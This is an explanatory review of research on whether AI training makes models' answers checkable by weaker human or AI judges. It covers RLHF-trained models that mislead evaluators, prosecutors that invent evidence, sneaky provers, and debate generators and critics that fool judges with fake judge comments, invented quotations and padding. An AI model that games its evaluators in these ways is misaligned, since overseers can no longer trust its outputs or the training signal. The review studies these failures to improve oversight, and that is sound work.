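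### More approval, but not more right answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models that are now far out of date. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs to solve coding problems.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried a task-specific reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on the preferences of chatbot users. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest of the tests that came with each problem, because people in a pilot study had usually checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own.

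They then hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge the answers, and ten students with programming experience to judge the programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and could read the passage, or ten minutes for each program and could run it. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know which version of the model they were judging.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
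|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the models' accuracy hardly changed. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged its answers more than half the time. If the model was right about half the time, it follows from these figures that evaluators also approved about ten percentage points fewer of its right answers, which greater leniency alone would not explain.

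Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes, more often rating wrong answers to the questions as correct with 100% confidence and wrong programs as correct with 75% confidence. The pay scheme discouraged people from answering "unsure", so Wen and colleagues warn against reading these ratings as true probabilities.

Training removed many of the faults that people use to catch the models' errors. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other partway through an answer. Afterwards, it argued consistently for the wrong option, and its fallacies were subtler. It had always invented evidence, but the inventions became more convincing. In one answer about open-access journals, it made up quotations full of economic figures, and the evaluator cited the "statistics" as a reason to agree.

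The trained programming model wrote less readable code, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators had to rely on tests. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

Wen and colleagues also trained versions that were rewarded only for choosing the right answer or passing every test. Accuracy rose, and approval of wrong outputs increased far less than under the original rewards. On the question-answering task, evaluators more often said they were unsure, because this training had not made the explanations convincing. But rewarding only correctness can make a model's reasoning harder to follow, so it isn't a complete solution.

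### Could the model have learned to be right?

The most serious objection to the experiment concerns its training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models scored arguments about a story without being given the story. The model being trained received only its beginning. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to choose the right answer.

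In the calculation, the reward model's scores barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and the model being trained had little chance of producing more right answers. It could therefore increase its reward only by sounding more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Training with the general reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

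This is good evidence that training on approval can improve accuracy when the judge can see what makes an answer right. It doesn't show that the remaining wrong answers became less convincing, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations. A model can become more accurate while its errors become more convincing. They also did not rerun the task-specific reward or retrain the programming model, although they found that training had cut off about a third of the programming problems.

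Wen's team said they left the information out deliberately, because real evaluators can't check long texts in a few minutes either. This is true of many lay judges. But a developer would normally let the model read the story, so the size of the effect in this experiment is a poor guide to ordinary training.

### Evidence from other models

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in a simulated online shop. Llama-3-8B advised buyers who wanted a particular feature but could see only the products' prices. The researchers had trained one version with RLHF for users' immediate satisfaction. The table shows how often each version told buyers that the cheapest product had the feature.

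| What the model knew | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |

The training raised the rate of true claims by about 10 points and the rate of false or unfounded ones by 56 to 64. The increase was largest when the model had no information, which fits the idea that persuading people is easier than being right when the model can't find the right answer. Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's internal beliefs from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. They concluded that the model had become less likely to report the truth, but not much more confused about it.

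Commercial models have had related problems. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's training data that found people tended to prefer answers matching a user's existing beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues agree that training on approval creates an incentive for models to mislead people, and say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback, but they question how much it happens when developers use paid annotators instead. Zhu and colleagues, who devised v_bal, report that training on preferences can also make explanations less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

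### Persuasion and accuracy

Research on political persuasion offers much more evidence about what changes people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 AI models that tried to change the views of 76,977 British adults on political issues. An AI model with web access then checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

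One method of increasing persuasion resembled training on approval. A reward model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. It then selected the reply with the highest predicted effect from at least 12 candidates. The table shows, in percentage points, how this and other changes affected persuasion and the share of accurate claims.

| Change | Persuasion | Accurate claims |
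|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (Llama) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Training on past persuasive conversations (Llama) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling Llama to use made-up information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The most persuasive of eight instructions was to use facts and evidence. With this instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the others. Of these claims, 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under another instruction.

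Inaccuracy was probably a side effect of trying to persuade rather than the reason people changed their minds. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, and the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once Hackenburg and colleagues accounted for the total number of claims.

These experiments show that an explanation can sound informative without being accurate. Readers who don't check a specific claim may still be impressed that the explanation includes it. The experiments can't show whether explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, because the political positions had no agreed right answer.

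A later study with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, suggests that people rarely notice the errors. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05) with people's sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. But some of the models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so a model can be persuasive without being inaccurate.

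Training a model directly on persuasion can increase fabrication sharply. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, and its reward depended mainly on how far it moved an AI juror towards conviction. After 100 training steps with a juror that started out doubtful, the models invented more than six claims per trial, up from about one.

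A more sceptical juror made this worse. The smaller model invented evidence in 73% of trials after training with a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials after training with a sceptical one. Scepticism doesn't help if the juror can't tell real evidence from false, because inventing more evidence may then be the easiest way to win.

### Would more time or better tools help?

Wen's evaluators were rushed. They had three minutes for passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read. The correct answers came from people without a time limit, so more time would presumably have prevented many of the mistakes.

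Giving judges more time would also make the evaluations less like those developers often use. Wen and colleagues point out that users who rate chatbots online may spend only a minute on each comparison. And more time helps only if the judge could eventually work out the answer, which a lay judge often can't.

In Hackenburg's 2026 study, when the AI had to write messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. But nobody tested whether people were then better at spotting the false claims.

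The programming evaluators had more time and could run the code. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, but their error rate still rose by 14 points. The training had rewarded programs for passing a couple of easy tests, and the evaluators also wrote easy tests.

A tool helps more when only right answers can pass it. Rewarding only programs that passed the full set of tests, which averaged 34 per problem, produced a model that misled people much less. Suppose a tool like this lets the judge in the calculation approve 90% of right answers and only 10% of wrong ones. On hard questions, getting 10 points more answers right would then raise overall approval by 8 points instead of 3. Raising approval of wrong answers by 10 points would still raise overall approval by 7, but it would be harder to do.

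Developers can also build such a check into the reward. Wei's prosecutors had a fixed list of evidence, so another AI model could identify claims that weren't on it. Combining penalties for these claims and other misleading tactics with instructions on acceptable tactics gave the best balance between persuasion and honesty. Training the models only to recognise fabrications did not reliably make them more honest.

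Tools that examine a model's internal activity may miss this kind of error. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that checks that activity for signs of deception. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but theirs did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval.

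## Can models be trained to write solutions that weaker judges can check?

Wen's models learned to win approval without answering correctly more often. Rewarding only correct answers removes the incentive to win approval with wrong ones, but it doesn't reward a model for writing solutions people can follow. So researchers have tried to reward solutions for being both correct and easy to check. The best-known attempts build on interactive proofs, in which a weak judge tests a powerful explainer who may be lying.

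### The judge commits first

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) turns the interactive proof into a game between two neural networks. The verifier is rewarded for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The more powerful prover is rewarded when the verifier says yes, even if that is wrong. Their rewards therefore align only when the correct answer is yes.

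The order in which the prover and verifier commit to their strategies matters. Suppose the verifier must decide whether a number has factors, and half the numbers do. If the verifier first commits to accepting only two factors that multiply to the number, the prover's best strategy is to supply real factors whenever they exist.

If the prover commits first, it does best to send the same useless message about every number. Its penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the verifier gives to yes. A useless message leaves p at 50%, so the penalty is always 0.69. Honest messages would bring no penalty on numbers with factors, but they would make the verifier, say, 99% sure of no on the primes, for a penalty of 4.6 on those and 2.3 on average. Anil and colleagues proved that when the verifier commits first, before seeing the question, any stable outcome of the game is complete and sound. There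 is no such guarantee when the prover commits first.

The game was tested on small images made of red and blue squares, with one plus sign in each image. The verifier had to determine whether the plus was a particular colour, but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the position of the plus when it was the right colour. Otherwise, it sent the position of the patch that looked most like a plus of that colour, which the verifier learned to reject.

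Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and kept training the prover to fool it. The verifier still accepted every true claim and almost no false ones. They ran the same test on a second verifier, which had never needed to check anything because its prover had always argued for the truth during training. This verifier accepted every claim, true or false, from a prover trained to fool it.

### A helpful prover and a sneaky one

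Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. The prover, a model from the GPT-4 family, solved grade-school math word problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be right. The prover was trained to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept when in its helpful role, and subtly flawed, wrong solutions that the verifier would accept when in its sneaky role.

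The researchers divided the training problems into two halves, one for each model, and trained in rounds:

1. They trained a fresh verifier on solutions from the starting model and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong ones.
2. They froze the verifier and trained a fresh prover in both roles, using reinforcement learning.
3. They added the new prover's solutions to the mixture for the next verifier.

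Let v be the verifier's score for a solution, and let q be 1 if the solution suits the prover's role (right for helpful, wrong for sneaky) and 0 if it doesn't. In theory, the prover's reward r must follow two rules:

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 0) for any scores v₁ and v₂

r(v₁, 1) > r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ > v₂

Under the first rule, a solution that suits the role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't. Under the second, the more convincing of two solutions that suit the role gets the higher reward. A reward of 1 + v when q is 1 and 0 otherwise would satisfy both rules.

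The reward that worked best in practice breaks the first rule. It compares a solution's score with the average score for the same problem and role. The table shows the reward for a solution scoring 1.5 above average and for any solution scoring below average.

| Role | Solution | 1.5 above average | Below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Right | +1.5 | −1 |
| Helpful | Wrong | −1.5 | −1 |
| Sneaky | Right | −1.5 | −1 |
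| Sneaky | Wrong | +1.5 | −1 |

A helpful prover loses a full point for a correct solution that is less convincing than average, but only half a point for a wrong one that scores 0.5 above average. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritised the role, but it worked less well. The two provers soon wrote in different styles, and they suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the mistake.

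The sneaky prover supplies the convincing mistakes that the verifier needs to learn from. In an early round, one wrong solution that scored highly was about the meaning of the word "lemonade", although the question was how many glasses were left. Later flaws were harder to spot. In one problem, two flatmates split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and each gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The sneaky prover divided 1,150 by 400, got 3.25 and rounded up to four gallons, or $100 each. The correct quotient is 2.875, so three gallons are enough and each flatmate owes $75. The rest of the solution is sound, and a reader who checks the division will find the error.

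Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version without roles, in which the reward was the verifier's score. This has the same weakness as training on approval, because a convincing wrong answer earns as much reward as a convincing right one. They trained each prover until it found the verifier's weak spots and its own accuracy dropped below 20%, then added its solutions to the next verifier's training data. The verifiers generally became harder to fool, so provers can make useful mistakes without being assigned a sneaky role. But people didn't get more accurate at judging the solutions from one round to the next.

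### What people could judge in 45 seconds

Legibility is how easily people can judge whether a model's written reasoning is correct. To measure it, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. They balanced the numbers of right and wrong solutions, excluded four people who did no better than chance, and kept 15,983 judgements.

Contractors could reliably tell the starting model's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. That model had learned from human-written mathematics. Contractors became slower and less accurate when judging a model trained only to get the right answer. This second model wrote longer solutions that worked through each problem in several ways, and late in training its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answer was correct. Contractors had the most trouble on problems the model could not reliably solve, which is where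 a check is most useful.

Training with the verifier avoided this. By the last round, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the starting model's, and the prover solved many more problems than the starting model. It still solved fewer than the model trained only for correctness.

Nearly all adults can do grade-school mathematics given enough time, so these contractors were rushed but not really lay judges. Length alone may also explain some of the difference, since a solution that works a problem three times takes longer to read.

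The main experiment also showed people only the helpful prover's solutions, both right and wrong. The data on sneaky solutions come from an earlier pilot that Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. Ten people judged the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the results. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round. The round-by-round comparison for the version without roles comes from the same pilot. There is therefore decent evidence that the training helps people catch a cooperative model's mistakes, but little evidence that it protects them from a deceptive one.

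### How weak the verifier can be

Kirchner and colleagues measured the verifier's size by the computing power used in its initial training, as a fraction of the prover's.

| Verifier's size relative to the prover | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, weak provers, poor legibility |
| 1/1,000 to about 1/63 | Training worked |
| Equal | Accurate provers, but poor legibility and no gain in the verifier's robustness |

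With the smallest verifier, one solution repeated a promise to introduce "useful notations" and gave 385 dollars as the age of a man who was 45. A verifier this weak may be unable to check solutions at all. When the verifier is as large as the prover, a sneaky prover can more easily predict its mistakes because the two models are alike. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that better training settings would have fixed either problem.

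They also attacked the verifiers with new provers trained only to be sneaky. After the first round, none of these provers fooled a verifier 1/100 their size within 8,000 training steps. Some could still fool a verifier 1/1,000 their size until the last of the five rounds. Such tests can't establish soundness, which has to hold against every explainer, but they show that tricks became harder to find.

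### The legibility tax

The legibility tax is the accuracy a model loses by learning to write reasoning that others can check. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of about 60% for Kirchner's helpful prover and about 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

Kirchner and colleagues thought their experiment might overstate how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained to write checkable solutions, because the prover had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it. Cole, by contrast, did not show the work of finding his factors on the blackboard.

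Kim and Lee used separate models to solve problems and to explain the solutions. They first trained a solver to get right answers and then froze it. A second model, the translator, rewrote the solver's working for the verifier and had to keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator received the correct answer so that it could argue for a wrong one. The solver and translators were versions of Llama 2, and the verifier was a smaller model.

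| Model | Accuracy on grade-school problems |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single prover, trained much as Kirchner's was | 22.3% |

As expected from the design, the combined system was almost exactly as accurate as the solver, because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. The gap between the combined system and the single prover may be inflated because, as Kim and Lee acknowledge, the single prover had no room to reason before writing its solution.

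Kim and Lee ran no human tests, so it is still unknown whether people can check the translations. They report that the translations became shorter and more structured, but a text that only persuades could also have those qualities.

The solver is wrong 43% of the time, and the translator must then present a wrong answer. Kim and Lee meant to penalise the translator for making wrong answers convincing, but the settings they report seem to work against this. A translation of a wrong answer loses 2 points if the verifier finds it less convincing than the average of four attempts. If it is more convincing than average, it loses at most about 1.7 points, because none of four numbers can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations above their mean. The translator therefore does better by making wrong answers at least moderately convincing. A test with people should examine the solver's mistakes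 separately.

Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, avoided the loss of accuracy in another way. Two copies of a model write each solution together, with a coin toss at every word to decide which continues. The pair is rewarded or penalised for the final answer, but only one copy learns, so it has to write reasoning that its weaker partner can continue. Working alone, the trained model was about as accurate as one trained in the usual way. When it took turns with the weaker model, it kept 99.8% of its solo score, while the model trained in the usual way kept 94.3%.

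But continuing someone's reasoning is different from finding the mistake in it, and Jiao and colleagues did not test mistake-finding. They do cite evidence that the problem persists in current models. For example, GPT-6 Astra plans its moves in some puzzle games in an algebraic shorthand it invented.

### Sounding only as sure as it should

A simpler approach is to teach a model to sound confident only when it is right. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, had a speaker model write ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A listener model then accepted or rejected each one. The researchers removed the answer itself from the text, so the listener had to go by how the speaker expressed it. They ranked the outcomes like this:

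right and accepted = wrong and rejected > right and rejected > wrong and accepted

They then trained the speaker to prefer the higher-ranked of two responses. Five crowdworkers judged 100 answers the model gave before this training and 100 it gave afterward. The table leaves out questions the crowdworkers already knew the answer to. Its figures also depend on the assumption that every answer not counted in the paper was wrong and that the crowdworkers rejected it.

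| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 of 37 (84%) | 30 of 37 (81%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 of 42 (76%) | 17 of 41 (41%) |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| Criterion (c) | −0.85 | −0.33 |

People accepted about half as many wrong answers and almost as many right ones. There were only five judges, but the drop in wrong answers accepted is statistically significant. Few of the methods covered so far have done as much to help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

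However, the trained model gives people nothing more to check. When asked which Michelle Pfeiffer film got a boost from a Coolio song (*Dangerous Minds*), it guessed a Batman film and said it wasn't sure. When asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it answered December, with 100% confidence and the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." A confident tone is useful only if the model reserves it for well-founded answers. A deceptive model could use the same tone for a false answer, and listeners would have no way to tell.

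The training also made the model more cautious. In automatic tests, it gave no answer to about a quarter of the questions, up from fewer than 1%. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that they deliberately ranked accepting a wrong answer as worse than rejecting a right one, which won't suit every use.

### Paying for a better judgement

A judge's decision to accept or reject an answer is a crude training signal, because a judge who moves from 55% to 95% confidence in a right answer accepts it both times. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the judge's probabilities instead. A model wrote a paragraph on a topic, and a reader, simulated by software during training, used it to answer a related question with probabilities. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader assigned to the right answer. People who read the trained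 model's paragraphs were better calibrated than people who read those of a model trained for factual accuracy, and about as accurate.

The logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probabilities (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025). The Brier score has the same property and is easier to work with here.

The following reward is an illustration that builds on these ideas. The judge gives a probability p₀ that an answer is right before reading the explanation, and p₁ after reading it. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the explainer earns the improvement in the judge's Brier score:

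reward = (p₀ − y)² − (p₁ − y)²

| Answer | Judge's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% → 90% | 0.16 − 0.01 = +0.15 |
| Right | 60% → 40% | 0.16 − 0.36 = −0.20 |
| Wrong | 60% → 90% | 0.36 − 0.81 = −0.45 |
| Wrong | 60% → 20% | 0.36 − 0.04 = +0.32 |

Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, the judge starts by giving each a 60% chance of being right, and an explainer is scored by how much it reduces the judge's squared error. An explainer that always raises the judge's estimate to 90% scores −0.09 per answer on average, which is worse than the zero it would score by changing nothing. One that raises the estimate to 90% for right answers and lowers it to 20% for wrong ones scores 0.22. If explainers were rewarded for the judge's approval instead, the first would score higher.

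This reward can go wrong in at least three ways. One is that the judge's starting probability has to match the share of right answers in training, and it may not. If 90 of the 100 answers were right and the judge still started at 60%, the explainer that always pushed the judge to 90% would gain an average of 0.09 per answer.

The explainer also must not choose the answer. It earns 0.36 for fully exposing a wrong answer but only 0.16 for fully establishing a right one, so if it chose the answer, it could score higher by giving wrong answers and then refuting them. Fixing the answer first, as Kim and Lee did, prevents this.

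The last problem, which ruined Anil's second verifier, is that a judge can settle on a code with an explainer if they learn together and the explainer is rewarded only for helping. For example, the explainer could start every right answer with "Clearly", and the judge's score would improve without any checking. This is harder if the judge doesn't learn, but a sneaky explainer is still needed to test whether the judge can be fooled.

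*Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) used a related reward for models that predict which of two images people prefer. Half the reward depended on choosing the right image. The other half depended on a frozen listener model, which read the reasoning without the final choice:

listener reward = max(0, p − 0.5)

Here p is the probability the listener assigned to the right image. The reward improved the model's accuracy. But it is zero whether the reasoning leaves the listener undecided or makes it certain of the wrong image, so it discourages the most misleading explanations no more than uninformative ones.

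### Where the right answers come from

All these methods need known answers during training. Kirchner's team used problems with a single numerical answer that software could check, and Stengel-Eskin's team used trivia questions with an answer key. But people most need checkable explanations when nobody knows the answer.

One hope is that what a model learns from this training will carry over to questions without known answers. Kirchner and colleagues trained on a single kind of problem and did not test this. Band and colleagues trained their model on trivia, and simulated readers were also better calibrated when it wrote about science, medicine and people's lives. That is encouraging evidence that training a model to state its confidence carries over to new subjects, but it doesn't show that training it to write checkable solutions would.

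Another option is to write the verifier by hand. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes earlier work by Noga Amit and colleagues, in which a model learns to convince a fixed verifier of this kind. The verifier is sound, meaning that no prover has more than a small chance of getting it to accept a wrong answer, so its acceptance can replace an answer key. But nobody knows how to write such a verifier for most questions people ask.

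In mathematics, the proof checker Lean can replace human graders. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses it to find the first faulty step in a proof and labels that step and everything after it incorrect. If Lean rejects a step, the method checks whether the error is in the mathematics or only in the code before labeling it. A verifier is then trained on the labeled proofs, written in ordinary language, so it can judge new ones without Lean. On four of five benchmarks, this verifier did better than one trained in the same way on a well-known set of about 800,000 human labels, with gains of 9 to 14 points on three of them. So far the method has trained only a checker, which could later be used to reward a prover.

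Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, did without known answers altogether. Several models answer the same question, and a small "expert" model predicts each one's answer with and without seeing another's. A model earns more if its answer helps the expert:

reward = ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer)

If this answer raises the expert's probability for the other answer from 20% to 60%, the reward is 1.10. If it lowers the probability to 10%, the reward is −0.69. The idea is that honest, informed answers help predict other informed models' answers more than invented ones do.

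Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, which lowered its accuracy. Training it with this reward then recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a model to judge answers directly worked less well, even with a 7-billion-parameter judge.

The proof that honesty earns a higher reward covers the case where one model deceives and the others are honest. If the models collude on a wrong answer or share a mistake, repeating that answer predicts the others' answers very well. In the training experiment, only one of the four models had instructions to deceive. The method also rewards truthful answers without testing whether a lay reader could check the reasons for them.

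## Does training models by debate keep the judge accurate?

Most ways of training a model to write checkable solutions need an answer key, but debate bases the reward on the judge's verdict instead. Irving and colleagues proposed training models this way in 2018, but most experiments since have only had existing models argue. In 2026 two teams used debate to train models on mathematics problems. They kept the known answers out of the debate training so they could use them to measure whether the models were learning mathematics or learning to fool the judge.

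In its simplest form, the training repeats these steps:

1. A generator writes a solution to a problem.
2. A critic, which is the same model with different instructions, attacks the solution.
3. A weaker judge, which stays fixed throughout, reads both and votes several times on whether the answer is right.
4. The generator's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of eight votes accept the solution, the generator earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25.
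5. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write whatever earned a high reward in each role.

Debate training is meant to ensure that a convincing wrong solution receives little reward, because the critic will expose it. But either debater can win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors, which is called judge hacking.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which a small model learned to argue about stories that the judge couldn't read. The model practised against itself before a judge of about GPT-4's ability. After training, it beat its starting version 82.5% of the time, and the judge became more accurate. Debaters also quoted more evidence from the story, but refuting each other did not yet seem to affect the verdicts. The researchers told each debater which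 answer to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to choose right answers.

### Training against a judge alone

Without a critic, the generator learns only what the judge approves of. Developers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and it has the same weakness as training on people's approval. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on grade-school mathematics with eight AI judges. The table shows the smallest model's results with three of the judges, before training and after 150 steps.

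| Judge | Answers accepted | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were generally fooled less badly by the end. But training with any of the judges didn't clearly make either of the two models better at mathematics. For the smallest model, this may be weak evidence about the judges, because rewarding correct answers didn't clearly help it either, though doing so raised the accuracy of a model three times its size by 5.4 points.

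In one case, the largest Qwen judge accepted a wrong solution to a problem about three children who drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. Each child's number was correct, but the solution gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Anyone who did the addition would have caught the error, but the judge had to answer yes or no without first writing out any steps.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found the same pattern when models trained on their own verdicts. The pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%.

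### Adding a critic

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind in August 2026, tested whether a critic prevents this. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as both generator and critic, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard contest for school students. The judge could solve about 67% of them alone. The generator solved slightly fewer at first but soon overtook the judge.

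Without a critic, the generator's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The generator learned to insert comments that seemed to come from the judge or a critic, and about 90% of its solutions had them by the time training was 30% complete. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

With a critic, the fake comments didn't appear, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the generator's accuracy held near its peak. On problems kept out of training, that peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the judge alone. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers.

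To track the judge, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let TP and FP be the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FN and TN the numbers of right and wrong answers that the judge rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a guessing judge averages 0. The hypothetical judge who heard 100 claims, 70 of them correct, has an MCC of 0.28 with no explanations, 0.09 with persuasive ones and 0.73 with checkable ones. Persuasive explanations lower MCC even though they slightly raise the judge's overall accuracy. MCC also falls when a judge starts rejecting right answers, so it can reveal hacking by the critic as well as by the generator.

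Debate raised peak accuracy by only two points, in a comparison of four debate runs with three runs without a critic. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is really higher at 99.87%, but concede that this is overconfident because they counted repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. In practice, keeping accuracy at its peak matters more than raising the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

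The comparison is also slightly uneven. The debate runs used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the generator to solve problems. The judge may therefore have stayed accurate longer partly because learning was slower.

One reason judge hacking is so easy to learn may be that the same trick works on every problem, whereas solving each problem correctly takes different mathematics. Consistent with this, a model trained on true answers got much lower rewards on new problems than on the ones it had practised, but a model trained on the judge's verdicts got almost the same rewards on both.

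### An even weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, the generator learned to fool this judge even sooner. Adding a critic helped, and adding a round in which the generator answered the critic helped more. The generator then became nearly as accurate as it had with the stronger judge and a critic. The extra round did not help the stronger judge.

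The debaters' arguments were less encouraging than the judge's accuracy. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The generator responded with capital letters and accusations. The judge paid more attention to mathematical details when the generator replied, but the researchers can't fully explain why its verdicts stayed accurate.

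### When the critic hacks the judge

Google DeepMind's first attempts at debate training set no limit on the length of a critique. The critiques kept growing, and the critic was soon winning on almost every problem because the judge favoured longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised the critic for exceeding them. This kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the critic started using bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. The researchers think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless something restricts the players.

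The cap can keep a critic from fully explaining an error. A critic needs few words to point out that 5 + 8 + 28 is 41, but a subtle error in a long proof may take more than 150 words to explain, especially to a weak judge. Better judges might need less protection from padding. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) audited several AI judges and found that a measure of their bias towards padded answers fell from 0.55 for a small model to about 0.13 for stronger ones, but training could still exploit the remaining bias.

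A short critique can also be dishonest. Under the usual instructions, the critic was supposed to be an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often confirmed them, but by the end it rarely did, because its reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution.

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) had more trouble with the critic in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They used easier competition problems, with a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters as both debaters and a Llama model with 8 billion as the judge. Each speech could run to 768 tokens, or very roughly 570 words. The critic learned to condemn every solution harshly, whether or not it was correct. When it had two speeches, it said in the first that the solution appeared correct, then denounced it in the second, after the generator's last chance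 to reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

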